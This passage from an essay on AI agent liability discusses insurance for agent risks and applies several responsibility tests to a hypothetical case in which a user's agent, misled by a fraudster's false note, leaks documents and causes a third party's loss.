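Insurance can spread those costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from existing policies that neither price the risk nor explicitly cover it. Insurers have begun to exclude agent risks, which leaves more businesses without cover. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers share incident data and test agents directly, they could explicitly cover these risks by 2030, with limits in the billions of dollars. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in that market.

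Insurers can't rely on past claims as they usually do, because agents change too fast. Trout and colleagues also warn that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, so one defect could cause many claims at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses from agents' observed behaviour instead. But an insurer that sets a price for a long-running agent in January may be covering a different model by March.

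Some people want to make insurance compulsory. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts met in Washington in October to discuss a scheme for catastrophic AI risks based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance and liability for nuclear power. They noted that such cover would be difficult to price.

Yao objects that insurance determines who pays, not who was responsible, and can make companies careless unless it is tied to safeguards. Lower premiums for agents with good logs and confirmation steps would help. Trout and colleagues write about businesses, but a private user could face the same uncertainty if her home insurance policy doesn't mention agents.

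### Nora's case and five variants

The table applies each test to Nora's case and five variants. No court has decided these cases, so the verdicts are inferences. The fraudster is to blame in every row but may be impossible to find, so the table covers only the other parties.

| | Who started it? | Who could control the step? | Who knew? | Who changed it last? | Who profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
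| Original case | Nora | Mostly the provider | The provider knew the general risk | Provider | Both |
| Nora ignored a clear alert about the false note | Nora | Both | Both | Provider | Both |
| Nora switched off a check on new recipients on day 50 | Nora | Nora, if the setting was clear | Nora, if it explained the risk | Nora | Both |
| Nora ran open-source software on her home computer | Nora | Mostly Nora | Possibly the model developer and the volunteers | Unclear | Nora and any paid model developer |
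| Nora's employer set the agent up | Employer | Employer and provider | Employer and provider | Provider | Employer and provider |
| Nora forgot the agent or died in the second week | Nora | Mostly the provider | Provider, if it could see that she was inactive | Provider | Provider |

In the original case, Nora is mainly responsible only under the starting test, which leaves out everything that happened after she connected the agent. She is partly responsible under the profit test because she benefited too.

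If she ignored a clear alert, the tests lead to different answers. She knew enough to prevent the leak, but so did the provider, which warned her and then let the email go out. If the documents were her own, she would have little to complain about. But it seems fairer for both her and the provider to pay for Tom's loss.

The case against Nora is stronger if she switched off the check and the setting explained what the check was for. In that case, she made the last change, and Yao's conditions for an informed waiver would apply. But if the check had interrupted her thirty times a day over harmless emails, the provider would deserve part of the blame for designing it that way.

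The open-source case is the hardest. Nora controls the computer but may not understand the software. The volunteers understand it, but they earn nothing and can't see her agent's memory. The model developer earns something if she uses a paid model, but it may know little about the software around that model. Keith reports that the Washington panel also thought liability was harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model. Tom could well fail to show that any of them had been careless.

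The tests give the most similar results when the employer set up the agent. None of them makes Nora responsible merely because the agent used her mailbox, though she could still be at fault if she ignored an alert at work.

The starting test can fail badly when the user dies. A human agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, but software can keep running unless something stops it. It would be strange to make Nora's heirs pay for emails the agent sent months after her funeral. If she had merely forgotten about the agent, she could have disconnected it at any time, so a small share of the fault might be fair. The provider would still have been better placed to notice that nobody was using it.

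### What the tests settle

Most of the tests support holding the provider mainly responsible for a hosted agent's memory, summaries and updates. They also support holding the user more responsible when she ignores a specific warning or knowingly removes a safeguard, and not holding an employee responsible when she merely uses what her employer set up. The fact that someone once started an agent is a weak reason to hold them responsible for everything it does later.

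This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of columns suggests. With a hosted product, the same company often controls the agent, knows the most about it and changes it, so three of the tests may reflect the same fact.

Other lines depend on what people value. The tests can't determine how much private correspondence a provider should store to help future victims prove their claims, or how many interruptions users should accept so that fewer forgotten agents keep running. They also can't determine who should bear Tom's loss when everyone was careful. Making the provider pay would raise prices for its other customers, and making Nora pay could ruin her financially for using an ordinary convenience.

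That choice is starkest for agents that people run on their own computers. Someone who cares most about victims might require users to insure these agents before running them, as drivers must insure their cars. Others who care more about the freedom to experiment with software would reject that requirement and accept that a few people like Tom will get no compensation.
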